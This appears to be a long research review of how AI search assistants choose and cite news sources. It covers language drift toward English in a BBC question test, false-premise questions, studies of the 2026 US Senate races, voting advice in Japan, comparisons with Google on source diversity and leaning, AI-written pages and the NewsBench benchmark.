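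The mariners question is an example of the explanation Suzgun and colleagues stress most, that the search returns an English page instead of the Hindi article. By their own figures, this seems to account for only part of the gap. A different source on the same topic caused 38.5% of the errors in Hindi (roughly 167) and 39.5% of those in French (roughly 92). That is a difference of about 75 errors, out of a total difference of about 200 between the two services. The other 125 or so must have come from other failures, such as finding nothing relevant.

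### Why searches drift towards English

English Wikipedia was the most cited site in the study and among the top three for five of the six services. Nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English. For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia received 3.1% of citations and Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi-language outlet, received 2.2%. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4%, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the leading Russian-language outlet. For Turkish questions, however, the most cited site was T24, a Turkish news site.

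These shares are small because the citations were spread over very many sites. English Wikipedia could lead the list for Hindi even if most citations went to Hindi pages, and Suzgun and colleagues do not report the overall split between languages. They also assigned one language to each site, although many sites publish in several. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers about mental health, shows how much the counting method can matter. When it counted only websites with national domains, 11.3% of the citations for Spanish questions suited the user's language. Adding Spanish pages on international sites raised the figure to 46.2%.

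Still, any drift towards English would affect many people, since more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. Suzgun and colleagues list four possible causes: there may be more English coverage of the events, training may have biased the models towards English, the search backends may rank English pages higher, or the models may write their queries in English. They could not determine which of these were responsible, but other studies help narrow them down.

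Models often write their search queries in English. Rudzki, in *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, analysed more than 20 million of ChatGPT's background searches for the monitoring company Peec AI. When users wrote in a language other than English, from a country where it is spoken, 43% of the searches were in English. Peec has a commercial interest in the finding, and most of the examples concern brands rather than news. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT strongly favours English pages, but that Google's AI search and Copilot do not.

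However, English queries alone cannot explain the poor results in Hindi. ChatGPT switched to English most often on Turkish questions, running at least one English search for 94% of them. Yet GPT-5 scored 85.7% on the BBC's Turkish questions, only three points below its English score. An extra English search may do little harm if the local-language search also finds good pages.

The drift seems more likely to come from the queries, the index or the ranking than from the model's preference among the pages it reads. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six open-weight models several relevant documents, translated one of them, and checked whether the model still cited it for the statement it supported. With English questions, all six models cited less accurately when the document was in another language. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, for instance, fell from 85.9% for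 English documents to 68.8% for Bengali ones. But when the question was in another language, models tended to favour documents in that language. A model given both a Hindi and an English page would therefore probably favour the Hindi page for a Hindi question, although the experiment did not include Hindi or commercial chatbots.

Ordinary search engines also underrepresent local news. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, looked up 1,901 news events from nine countries and varied the user's language and location. For local users, 41.3% of the news that search engines returned was local, and with four AI models the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Because these searches used local settings, American servers cannot fully explain why chatbots miss local reporting.

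Newer models are better at changing languages than at choosing the right one. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 puzzles whose clues they could follow only by searching in at least two languages. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 69.7%. Only 5.8% of the ten models' errors came from getting stuck in English or the language of the question. In 22.2% of errors the model switched to a wrong language, and in 37.8% it searched in only some of the languages it needed. The puzzles were deliberately obscure, so these rates do not apply to news, but a Hindi story that only a village paper has covered could pose a similar problem.

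### Each model's own set of outlets

Although every question came from a BBC article, half the chatbots almost never cited the BBC. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers, and no other chatbot cited it in more than 7%. Suzgun and colleagues think this probably has as much to do with the BBC's blocks on AI crawlers as with the quality of each search tool.

Access to the BBC was evidently not essential. Claude never cited it and still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other outlets had reported the same facts. Access may have helped Grok, which cited the BBC only 2.1 times a day for Hindi, the service on which it did worst, and between 7.9 and 9.2 times a day for each of the other five services. This is only a correlation in one model, and Gemini 3 Flash did better in Hindi despite citing the BBC much less overall.

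The chatbots also differed in their other sources. Claude often cited Aaj Tak for Hindi questions and the Belarusian news site Zerkalo for Russian ones, and it cited no Guardian articles for four of the six services. GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera for Arabic questions and also frequently cited the Arabic edition of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Many of the Gemini models' citations were redirect links that hid the page behind them, so their sources could not be traced in the same detail.

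Across the six models, how often a model cited sources was only weakly correlated with its accuracy (0.31), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and ranked third. The researchers told the models to cite every source they consulted, but these profiles still cover only the sources that were cited.

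### Questions that contain a false detail

People often misremember the news, and a mistake in the question can steer both the search and the answer, as happened when a model was asked about PayPal's former chief executive. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in questions from the US & Canada service over four days. They gave 100 of these questions to each of four models. The only correct answer was an added sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer".

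After the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson died at 84, for example, GPT-5 was asked for the birth name of his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., in a question with the false premise that the son had died at that age. GPT-5 gave the son's birth name without mentioning that he was alive.

| Model | Ordinary questions right | False-premise questions right | False premises spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
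| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

A model counted as spotting a false premise if it pointed out or corrected the premise in its reasoning. Claude did so for 78 questions but got only 46 right, so at least 32 times it spotted the false premise and was still marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues describe this as a failure to recover the right answer, but the scoring may explain some cases. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC's figure was 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that corrected the name and chose 53% would have helped a user but been marked wrong.

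Grok 4 shows the opposite pattern, answering correctly at least 11 times without pointing out the falsehood in the question. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that its search recovered the true facts anyway. Grok may instead have found nothing to support the question as worded and chosen "insufficient information" without working out why. Either way, the user would not learn that the question contained a mistake.

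GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises. This is more worrying than its score of 19%, because it does not depend on which option the researchers counted as right. The test was small and in English only, and its questions were written to mislead. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive.

Chatbots did better in a later test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which asked them about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The models were newer, but the task was probably easier too, because a search can often find a fact-check of a false story that has circulated widely. In the earlier test, the researchers had just made up the false details, so nobody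 had published a correction.

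## Five models asked about the 2026 US Senate races

Each BBC question had one right answer, but voters often ask more open questions. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) studied one such question in *Inside AI's election news diet*, published in the research newsletter Free Systems. Every day from 17 October to the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, they asked five models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race on each day. The question did not specify whether the voter needed to know how to vote, where the candidates stood or who was ahead, so the model had to choose what to look up.

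### What each model searched for

Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini searched mainly for positions and hardly ever for polls. Grok looked up nearly everything, including the candidates, the main issues and how to vote.

A model chooses what to search for before the search backend ranks any pages. If it never searches for a candidate's positions, it is unlikely to receive a campaign website, whichever index it uses. Part of the difference in what the models read therefore probably comes from their queries. To find out how much, someone would have to run Claude's queries through GPT's search tool and GPT's queries through Claude's.

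Claude's answers may still have included the candidates' positions, which could have come from training data on a sitting senator's record or from news reports on the race.

### What each model cited

About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a government or campaign site. Miyazaki and Thompson compare GPT to a civic guide and Claude to a news desk.

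Campaign sites are good evidence of what candidates promise, but they leave out the case against those candidates. Yang and colleagues shifted models' answers with documents like these, accurate but arguing for one side. Reading the opponent's site as well would help, if the model finds both. News reports are more likely to include criticism of each candidate, but they may concentrate on who is winning.

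The models also differed in which news outlet they cited most. It was the Associated Press (AP) for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, the public broadcaster PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. For most pairs of models, source overlap was below 10%, even when both answered an identical question on a single day.

This figure probably exaggerates how much the models' information differed. Yahoo republishes reports from AP and other outlets, so GPT and Claude could cite different URLs for the same article. A model's sources can also change from one run to the next. The low overlap between models would be more striking if repeated runs of a single model had many more sources in common.

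### Betting odds and polls

Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, more often than any site that averages polls. Straight Arrow News' *Kalshi unveils 'Midterms Hub' ahead of 2026 elections* describes a Kalshi site that combines odds for individual races, comparisons with polls, and news from various outlets.

A poll estimates the share of voters who support a candidate, while betting odds estimate the chance that she will win. Suppose she leads by 4 points in the polls, and the errors in such leads follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Her chance of winning is then Φ(4/5), or about 79%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A voter who mistook this for her share of the vote would expect a landslide, although a 4-point lead could mean only 52% to 48%.

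Even readers who know that the number is a probability can misread it. Rakich, interviewed by the journalism magazine CJR, said people see a 70% chance and round it up to 100%. A chatbot that quotes Kalshi without explaining the number could therefore make a close race sound settled.

### How good the answers were

Other researchers checked the answers directly. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes the LLM Election Observatory, which Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III lead at MIT. Every few days, their team asked popular chatbots the same questions, on subjects such as the certification of results and who would win, to follow how the answers changed as the election approached. They also varied the user's location, party and identity.

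States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers, on practical questions such as how to register. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, none did. The comparison is imperfect because the first round covered six states and the second only three. Google had also begun to answer many election questions with only links, so at least 79 of the 402 responses in the second round contained no prose that could be wrong. Google's change does not explain ChatGPT's improvement.

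Answers without errors could still be incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Most of the omissions involved Arizona, where at least nine people were running and more could still enter. For these questions, ChatGPT gave an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links per answer, and the chatbots almost never linked directly to a state election site. But when asked for the nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned such a site 88.2% of the time. The type of question affects which sources are used, so GPT's tendency to use government sites in the Senate study may not extend to other election questions.

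Results are much worse under stricter marking. Bloomberg Government reported in May that Forum AI had failed 90% of the election answers it marked, on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. On the eve of the election, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

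Some problems start with the sources. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that chatbots disputed election conspiracy theories but frequently gave inaccurate answers to election questions. In *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden, who co-wrote the center's brief, said that many of the broken links in the answers led to the Department of Justice or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Trump administration had taken those pages down, leaving fewer official sources for a search tool to find. Norden also asked what chatbots would do if such agencies began to publish false information. The experiments with invented sources give some reason for concern, because most models favored information from government agencies over information from private individuals.

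*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, compared the chatbots' citations with their accuracy. The chatbots cited very different mixes of sources, but the mix had no clear correlation with accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did similarly well with different sources. This fits the BBC test, in which Claude did well without citing the BBC.

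### Voting advice in Japan

A party recommendation has no correct answer, so sources might matter more. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested this during Japan's lower-house election of February 2026. They invented voters who differed in gender, region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Most voters also had an opinion on one of 12 issues. The researchers required five model configurations, all with search on, to recommend one of 11 parties, and sent 36,300 requests in all.

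When the voter gave no opinion, the models recommended the Communist Party in 0 to 7.3% of answers. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, that party's share rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. At least two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on the issue. Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern in March with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

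They trace it to what the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata*, on its open website in the format of an ordinary news site, while major Japanese newspapers restrict AI crawlers. The party's site was among the five most cited sites for four of the five configurations.

The explanation is plausible, but the differences between models count against it. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. Grok with web search alone relied more on national newspapers, which were the most common type in 48.0% of its answers. Yet opposition to constitutional change pushed the two Grok configurations furthest towards the Communists. If party websites were the main cause, we would expect Grok to have moved less.

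Training could also be responsible. The Communist Party is about a century old, while Reiwa dates from 2019, so the models' training data probably includes far more about the Communists' views on the constitution. Miyazaki and Hall later repeated the experiment with search on and off, but they still leave separating the effects of training and search to future work.

### Grok, X and the New York Times

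The Japanese study also compared Grok 4.1 Fast with and without access to X. With access, Grok cited X more than any other site, but its recommendations hardly changed. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party lost 1.4 percentage points and the Communists 1.0, while Reiwa gained 1.9, the largest change for any party. Overall, Grok moved slightly to the left, although many people expect posts on X to pull it to the right.

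The voters' stated opinions may have limited the posts' effect. Among voters who gave no opinion, Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats 49.8% of the time without X and 40.7% with it. Each figure comes from about 300 answers at most, so the difference is only suggestive.

In the Senate study, Grok's preference for the New York Times shows that it used mainstream reporting heavily, which is evidence against the idea that it mainly repeats X. But Miyazaki and Thompson were ranking news outlets, not platforms like X, so Grok could still have cited X more often than the New York Times. In Japan, it cited X more than Nikkei, its top newspaper there. The amount of X material also depends on whether Grok's separate X search tool is switched on.

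X was more prominent in a study by Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. On 21 October, Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in each of 479 races, and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's coverage, reports that X appeared in Grok's search results for 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide for 39%, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. Grok also found nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

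The two studies used different questions, which may explain much of the contrast. A request for a recommendation is likely to return voter guides, many of them written by activists, while a more general question about a race is more likely to return news.

### Different conclusions or different emphasis

Convovo's two models usually chose candidates from opposite parties. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts from 1,437 answers per model. GPT named a Democrat or a Republican in 1,111 answers and chose the Democrat in 97.4% of them. Grok named one in 1,038 answers and chose the Republican in 91.7%. Most of the remaining answers were refusals. The models often picked candidates with little local support. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

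The sources may have contributed to this split, but the study does not establish that they did. In a follow-up without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Search may have given Grok what it needed to choose, but the researchers had also added the candidates' names and parties to the question, which could have prompted the refusals. The result is also a poor guide to everyday use, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's original question.

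Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) tracked four chatbots' answers to more ordinary questions about six races for two months. The chatbots agreed on health care but differed on prices, and Grok leaned Republican. Voting Monitor's *Michigan Senate Race 2026* found a split of about 51 to 45% across eight models between the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, and the Republican, Mike Rogers, but one Grok model favoured Rogers by 12.5 points.

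A chatbot's answers can change in emphasis even when its sources stay much the same. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents preliminary results from a Princeton study of 160 American ChatGPT users. Just before the election, each user asked the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, and the researchers found no substantial difference in its sources between the two settings. The slant seemed to come from which points the answers stressed. Two chatbots could therefore differ in emphasis for reasons unrelated to their search tools.

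Predictions probably depend more on sources, since a forecaster without recent polls has to rely on older patterns. Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, tested this informally two weeks before the election. He told ten chatbots to consult the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model, and all ten predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that the Republicans would keep it. Wheeler asked for only one answer each time, so some of the six might have changed their prediction even with the same sources.

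## AI answers compared with Google on source diversity and political leaning

Long before chatbots could search the web, researchers were checking whether Google sent most readers to a few news outlets and whether it favoured one political side. In November 2017, Trielli and Diakopoulos repeatedly recorded the three articles in Google's Top Stories box for 188 search terms about current events (*Search as News Curator*, 2019). Twenty outlets received 52.1% of the appearances, and CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post alone received 23.0%.

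The Top Stories box also leaned left. Outlets shared more by liberal than by conservative Facebook users made up 62.4% of appearances, those shared more by conservatives made up 11.3%, and the rest had no rating. Some of this tilt came from the supply of news. For the same searches, GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world, held 2.2 times as many articles from left-leaning as from right-leaning outlets, while the ratio in Top Stories was 3.2. Google's selection therefore seems to have increased an existing tilt, although only about a sixth of the GDELT articles came from outlets with a rating. Stanford University (2019) reported that a study of search results for US election candidates found mostly centrist sources and no overall bias towards either party.

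Another fear was that Google would show Democrats and Republicans different news, creating a "filter bubble". *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018) found little evidence of this in the results pages of 187 people. *More of the Same* collected results from 1,598 Americans on five platforms and found that the top ones were much the same for everyone.

Strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed more in the news they chose to visit than in the news Google showed them. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used a browser extension to record what volunteers saw on Google and what they then opened. They scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). In 2020, the news Google showed to the two groups differed by an average of 0.037.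 The gap was 0.096 for the results they opened and 0.134 for all the news sites they visited.

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that an outlet's rank in search results influenced people's choices more than their familiarity with the outlet did. It also found that outlets drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than they did otherwise.

With an AI assistant, the model makes much of this choice, so the reassuring findings about Google may not carry over. Snippets could also have more influence, because models often read only the snippets. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that Google's snippets were generally more partisan than the pages they summarised.

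### Which news outlets AI search cites

The largest study of news citations, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), analysed 366,087 citations from AI Search Arena, a site where users put a question to two AI search models and vote for the better answer. The citations came from 12 models between March and May 2025, and only 9% were to news sites.

| News citations by | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
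|---|---|---|---|
| Share going to the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of different outlets | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Share going to right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Share going to high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

OpenAI's models relied heavily on two news agencies, Reuters (22.8%) and the Associated Press (12.2%). Most of each company's news citations went to outlets Yang classes as centre, but right-leaning outlets were almost absent, and he describes a "pronounced liberal bias" across all three companies.

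In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets had a significant effect on which answer users preferred. Users did prefer longer answers. A developer that relied on such votes would have little reason to improve its models' sources.

Yang did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so his figures cannot show whether AI search is more concentrated than Google. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, and looked up the same topics on Google News.

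Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News could be due to chance. GPT-4o-Mini also spread its links less evenly among outlets than Google News did. GPT-4o-Mini and Claude returned outlets politically further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini returned outlets slightly further to the left.

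Each model also favoured particular kinds of source. Claude often returned official and campaigning sites, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch, even when asked for news. GPT-4o-Mini returned 68 outlets with OpenAI partnerships more often than the other systems did, and ranked them higher. The partnerships may have caused this, but OpenAI may also have chosen partners whose reporting its search tool would have favoured anyway.

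These patterns were fairly stable. Describing the user as rich or poor, old or young, male or female, or left- or right-wing made no significant difference to the main results. When Minici and colleagues repeated requests to GPT-4o-Mini, the median source overlap between runs was 80%. The models in the Senate study mostly shared less than 10% of their sources. The 80% overlap makes random variation between runs a less likely explanation for that low figure, but the two studies used different models and requests.

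### Fewer sources per answer, more across the web

A third study seems to contradict the second. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. They concluded that the AI engines cited a more diverse range of sites. Of all the sites that appeared, 37% came up only in AI answers, 25% only in traditional search, and 38% in both.

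The studies counted different things:

| What the researchers counted | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per answer, all kinds of site (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| News outlets per topic over a week (Minici and colleagues) | 19.8 | 11.1 to 15.2 |
| News outlets across all 24 topics (Minici and colleagues) | 291 | 117 to 157 |
| Sites that only this kind of search returned (Zhang and colleagues) | 25% | 37% |

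An AI search engine can show each user fewer sites than an ordinary search engine but cite more sites overall. For example, if 100 people each ask a different question, an ordinary engine might show all of them the same ten sites, while an AI engine might cite four sites to each person and never repeat one. The AI engine would then cite 400 sites in total, and the ordinary engine only ten. The three models that Minici and colleagues tested also rank differently depending on whether outlets are counted per topic or across all topics. Gemini returned the most outlets per topic but the fewest across all 24 topics, because it kept returning the same ones.

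The queries in the larger study came mainly from trending searches, and the biggest categories were entertainment, society and sport. An AI engine that finds obscure fan sites for questions about celebrities will score well on diversity, even if it uses a narrow range of sources for questions about a war or an election. The study also compared six AI engines with two ordinary search engines, and six engines would probably find more unique sites than two even if they all worked the same way.

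The choice of index can also reverse a result. Several of these studies use the Gini index, which is the average difference between two sites' citation counts, divided by twice the average count. It is 0 when every site has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites have nearly all of them. If an engine cites ten outlets ten times each, its Gini index is 0 and its concentration index (HHI) is 0.1. If it then also cites ten new outlets once each, the Gini index rises to 0.41, suggesting more concentration, while the HHI falls to 0.08, suggesting less.

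In Yang's data, Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google (0.77 against 0.69), partly because it cites so many outlets only once or twice. The shares he lists imply an HHI of about 0.08 for OpenAI and about 0.01 for Perplexity and Google. OpenAI is the most concentrated on both measures, but the Gini index makes the gap look much smaller than it is.

All six AI engines had a lower Gini index than Google and Bing in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The difference was statistically significant only for Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and for ChatGPT only against Google. Gemini cited nothing in 38% of its answers and Grok in 82%, so their citations came from an unusual subset of questions.

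For news, the evidence from 2025 suggests that AI search drew on fewer outlets than Google News, both for a single topic and overall. That evidence covers one week and three models that developers have since replaced, and the models listed articles instead of answering questions. The number of sources that assistants cite may also have changed. In an audit published in May 2026, ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 pages per answer, and three other assistants cited between 7.3 and 8.4. The audit used different questions, but it shows that an AI answer can cite at least as many sources as a page of Google results.

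An AI model can cite very different sites from Google's top results even when it searches with Google. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sites that AI models cited with Google's top ten on 1,000 consumer questions, such as which smartphones are most reliable. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity. It was only 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini used Google Search. Part of the gap comes from the number of sites cited, since an answer that cites four sites can have an overlap of at most 40% with a list of ten. The rest probably comes from the queries that Gemini wrote and which of the results it cited.

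### How researchers score an outlet's leaning

Most of these studies give each outlet a single bias score and apply it to everything the outlet publishes, without checking the cited articles themselves.

One way to measure an outlet's political leaning is to match Twitter accounts to US voter registration records and compare the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who share links to the outlet. If 3% of the Democrats and 1% of the Republicans share links to it, a score of this kind is (1 − 3)/(1 + 3) = −0.5. Yang used scores from a panel of more than 1.5 million accounts, and classed outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

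A score of zero means that Democrats and Republicans share an outlet equally. Robertson and colleagues point out that such an outlet isn't necessarily neutral, and that people sometimes share an article to denounce it. Even for foreign outlets, the score depends on which Americans share their links, so Yang's left-leaning group includes the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business outlet RBC. Some of the "left-leaning" citations therefore have little to do with American politics.

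The studies also use different cut-offs. Trielli and Diakopoulos counted any score below zero as left-leaning, which put the New York Times on the left, while Yang used a wider middle band and counted it as a centre outlet. Comparing the 62.4% for Google's Top Stories with the 14.5 to 26.3% for AI search therefore does not show that AI search is less left-leaning.

The other common method relies on human raters. Minici and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that places outlets on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. This avoids guessing an outlet's leaning from who shares its links, but the result depends on the raters' judgement and on what they consider the centre.

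Researchers can take rank into account when they score a whole page of results. Robertson and colleagues averaged the scores from the top result down to each position on the page, then averaged those averages. For three outlets with scores of −0.6, 0 and +0.6, in that order, the running averages are −0.6, −0.3 and 0, so the page scores −0.3. If the order is reversed, it scores +0.3. A simple average would be zero in both cases and would not reflect the extra attention the top result gets.

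Finally, the studies use different baselines for political leaning. Yang measured it from the midpoint of the scale, while Minici and colleagues measured it from Google News. If a model's sources average −0.5 and those of Google News average −0.8, the model leans left by the first standard and right by the second, so the two studies' findings do not conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that the sources of all eight engines, including Google and Bing, leaned left of MBFC's midpoint on average, so a left-leaning mix of sources is evidently not unique to AI search.

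Quality scores have similar weaknesses. Wikipedia made up nearly a third of the rated citations in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and MBFC rates it slightly below the middle of the study's credibility scale. Gemini cited Wikipedia most and ranked as the least credible engine. Bing ranked as the most credible, largely because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com. These rankings are a poor measure of how the engines handle news.

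### From leaning sources to leaning answers

Even a perfect leaning score would measure the politics of the outlet rather than the answer. Yang's data counts the public broadcaster PBS as left-leaning, but an answer that cites PBS for the death toll from the ferry sinking has no political side and may be entirely accurate. An assistant might also cite a newspaper to report a claim that the newspaper disputes.

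Answers can shift politically even when their sources barely change, as in the Princeton study of ChatGPT's memory, where answers moved slightly towards the user's party.

The tilt in citations could still affect answers. In the experiment with accurate but one-sided documents, answers shifted clearly when about a third of what the model read argued for one side. A similar imbalance on a contested policy question might have the same effect in a real product, but none of the three large comparisons tested this.

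### Pages written by AI

An outlet's name is a poor guide to a page's quality if AI wrote the page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They extracted the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the pages. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

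The true share could be higher than 16%. In a first test, Pangram correctly classified all 400 texts, half human-written and half AI-generated. But in a second test, it missed 31.4% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages and never flagged a human-written one, the true share would be 0.16/(1 − 0.314), or about 23%.

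Pangram could also err in the other direction. The human texts in the first test all dated from before 2022, so the test did not show how Pangram classifies pages that people wrote and then polished with AI. Some of the flagged pages were on a US government archive of medical papers, where such editing seems likely. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages for disclosures of AI use and found none, so they could not confirm the results that way.

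The study did not check the flagged pages' accuracy, and a page written by AI is not necessarily wrong. The more specific danger is that an assistant will use another AI system's mistake as evidence. Factually, one of the sites with the most flagged pages, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits on its homepage that "accuracy is hard". An assistant that cites it is relying on another AI system's interpretation of the web. If both systems drew on the same poor article, their agreement would look to the user like independent confirmation.

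The flagged pages were spread across many sites, two-thirds of which had only one, so blocking a short list of sites would achieve little. Few of the 25 sites cited most in the audit were news outlets, so its findings apply more to general questions on public issues than to breaking news. Still, AI can produce a page about a new event in seconds, which makes it well suited to filling data voids.

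### Scoring sources by expert standards

Ratings of whole outlets do not distinguish a court document from a blog post about it. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to make that distinction. It comes from Forum AI, the organisation that gave chatbots poor marks on election questions. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards, other specialists applied them to sample answers, and the team then tuned AI judges to match the specialists' judgements.

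A judge classifies each cited source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal, and decides whether it is a state-controlled media organisation. A formula that the paper does not give converts these labels into a score from 0 to 100. The specialists agreed well on the type of source, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). On state control, alpha was 0.93 for the sources they used to develop the standards but 0.69 for a new set.

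In May 2026, the team tested four models on 3,135 questions, with search available:

| Model | Source quality (0–100) | Answers with no false claim | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 4.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 3.07% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 0.85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 3.62% |

Claude had the best sources, but 41.1% of its answers contained false claims. GPT-5.5 gave by far the most accurate answers despite having mediocre sources. Claude's answers contained more claims, and so more chances for error, but its error rate per claim was also about five times GPT-5.5's.

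NewsBench's source scoring may explain some of this mismatch. The score depends on the kind of source an answer cites, not on whether the page supports the claim. It does not yet penalize invented sources, and it excludes answers that cite nothing. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because the specialists often disagreed about whether a claim was false (alpha was 0.39) and the AI judge tended to reject claims that they accepted. Four models are too few to establish how source quality and accuracy are related.

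NewsBench also rates the political leaning of the answers themselves. Among answers that failed its neutrality test and had a clear direction, Grok's leaned right 4.2 times as often as left, while the other three models' leaned mostly left. Zhang and colleagues found that the sources of an earlier model, Grok 3, leaned left on average. This is only weak evidence that an answer can lean the opposite way from its sources, because the two studies used different models and questions.

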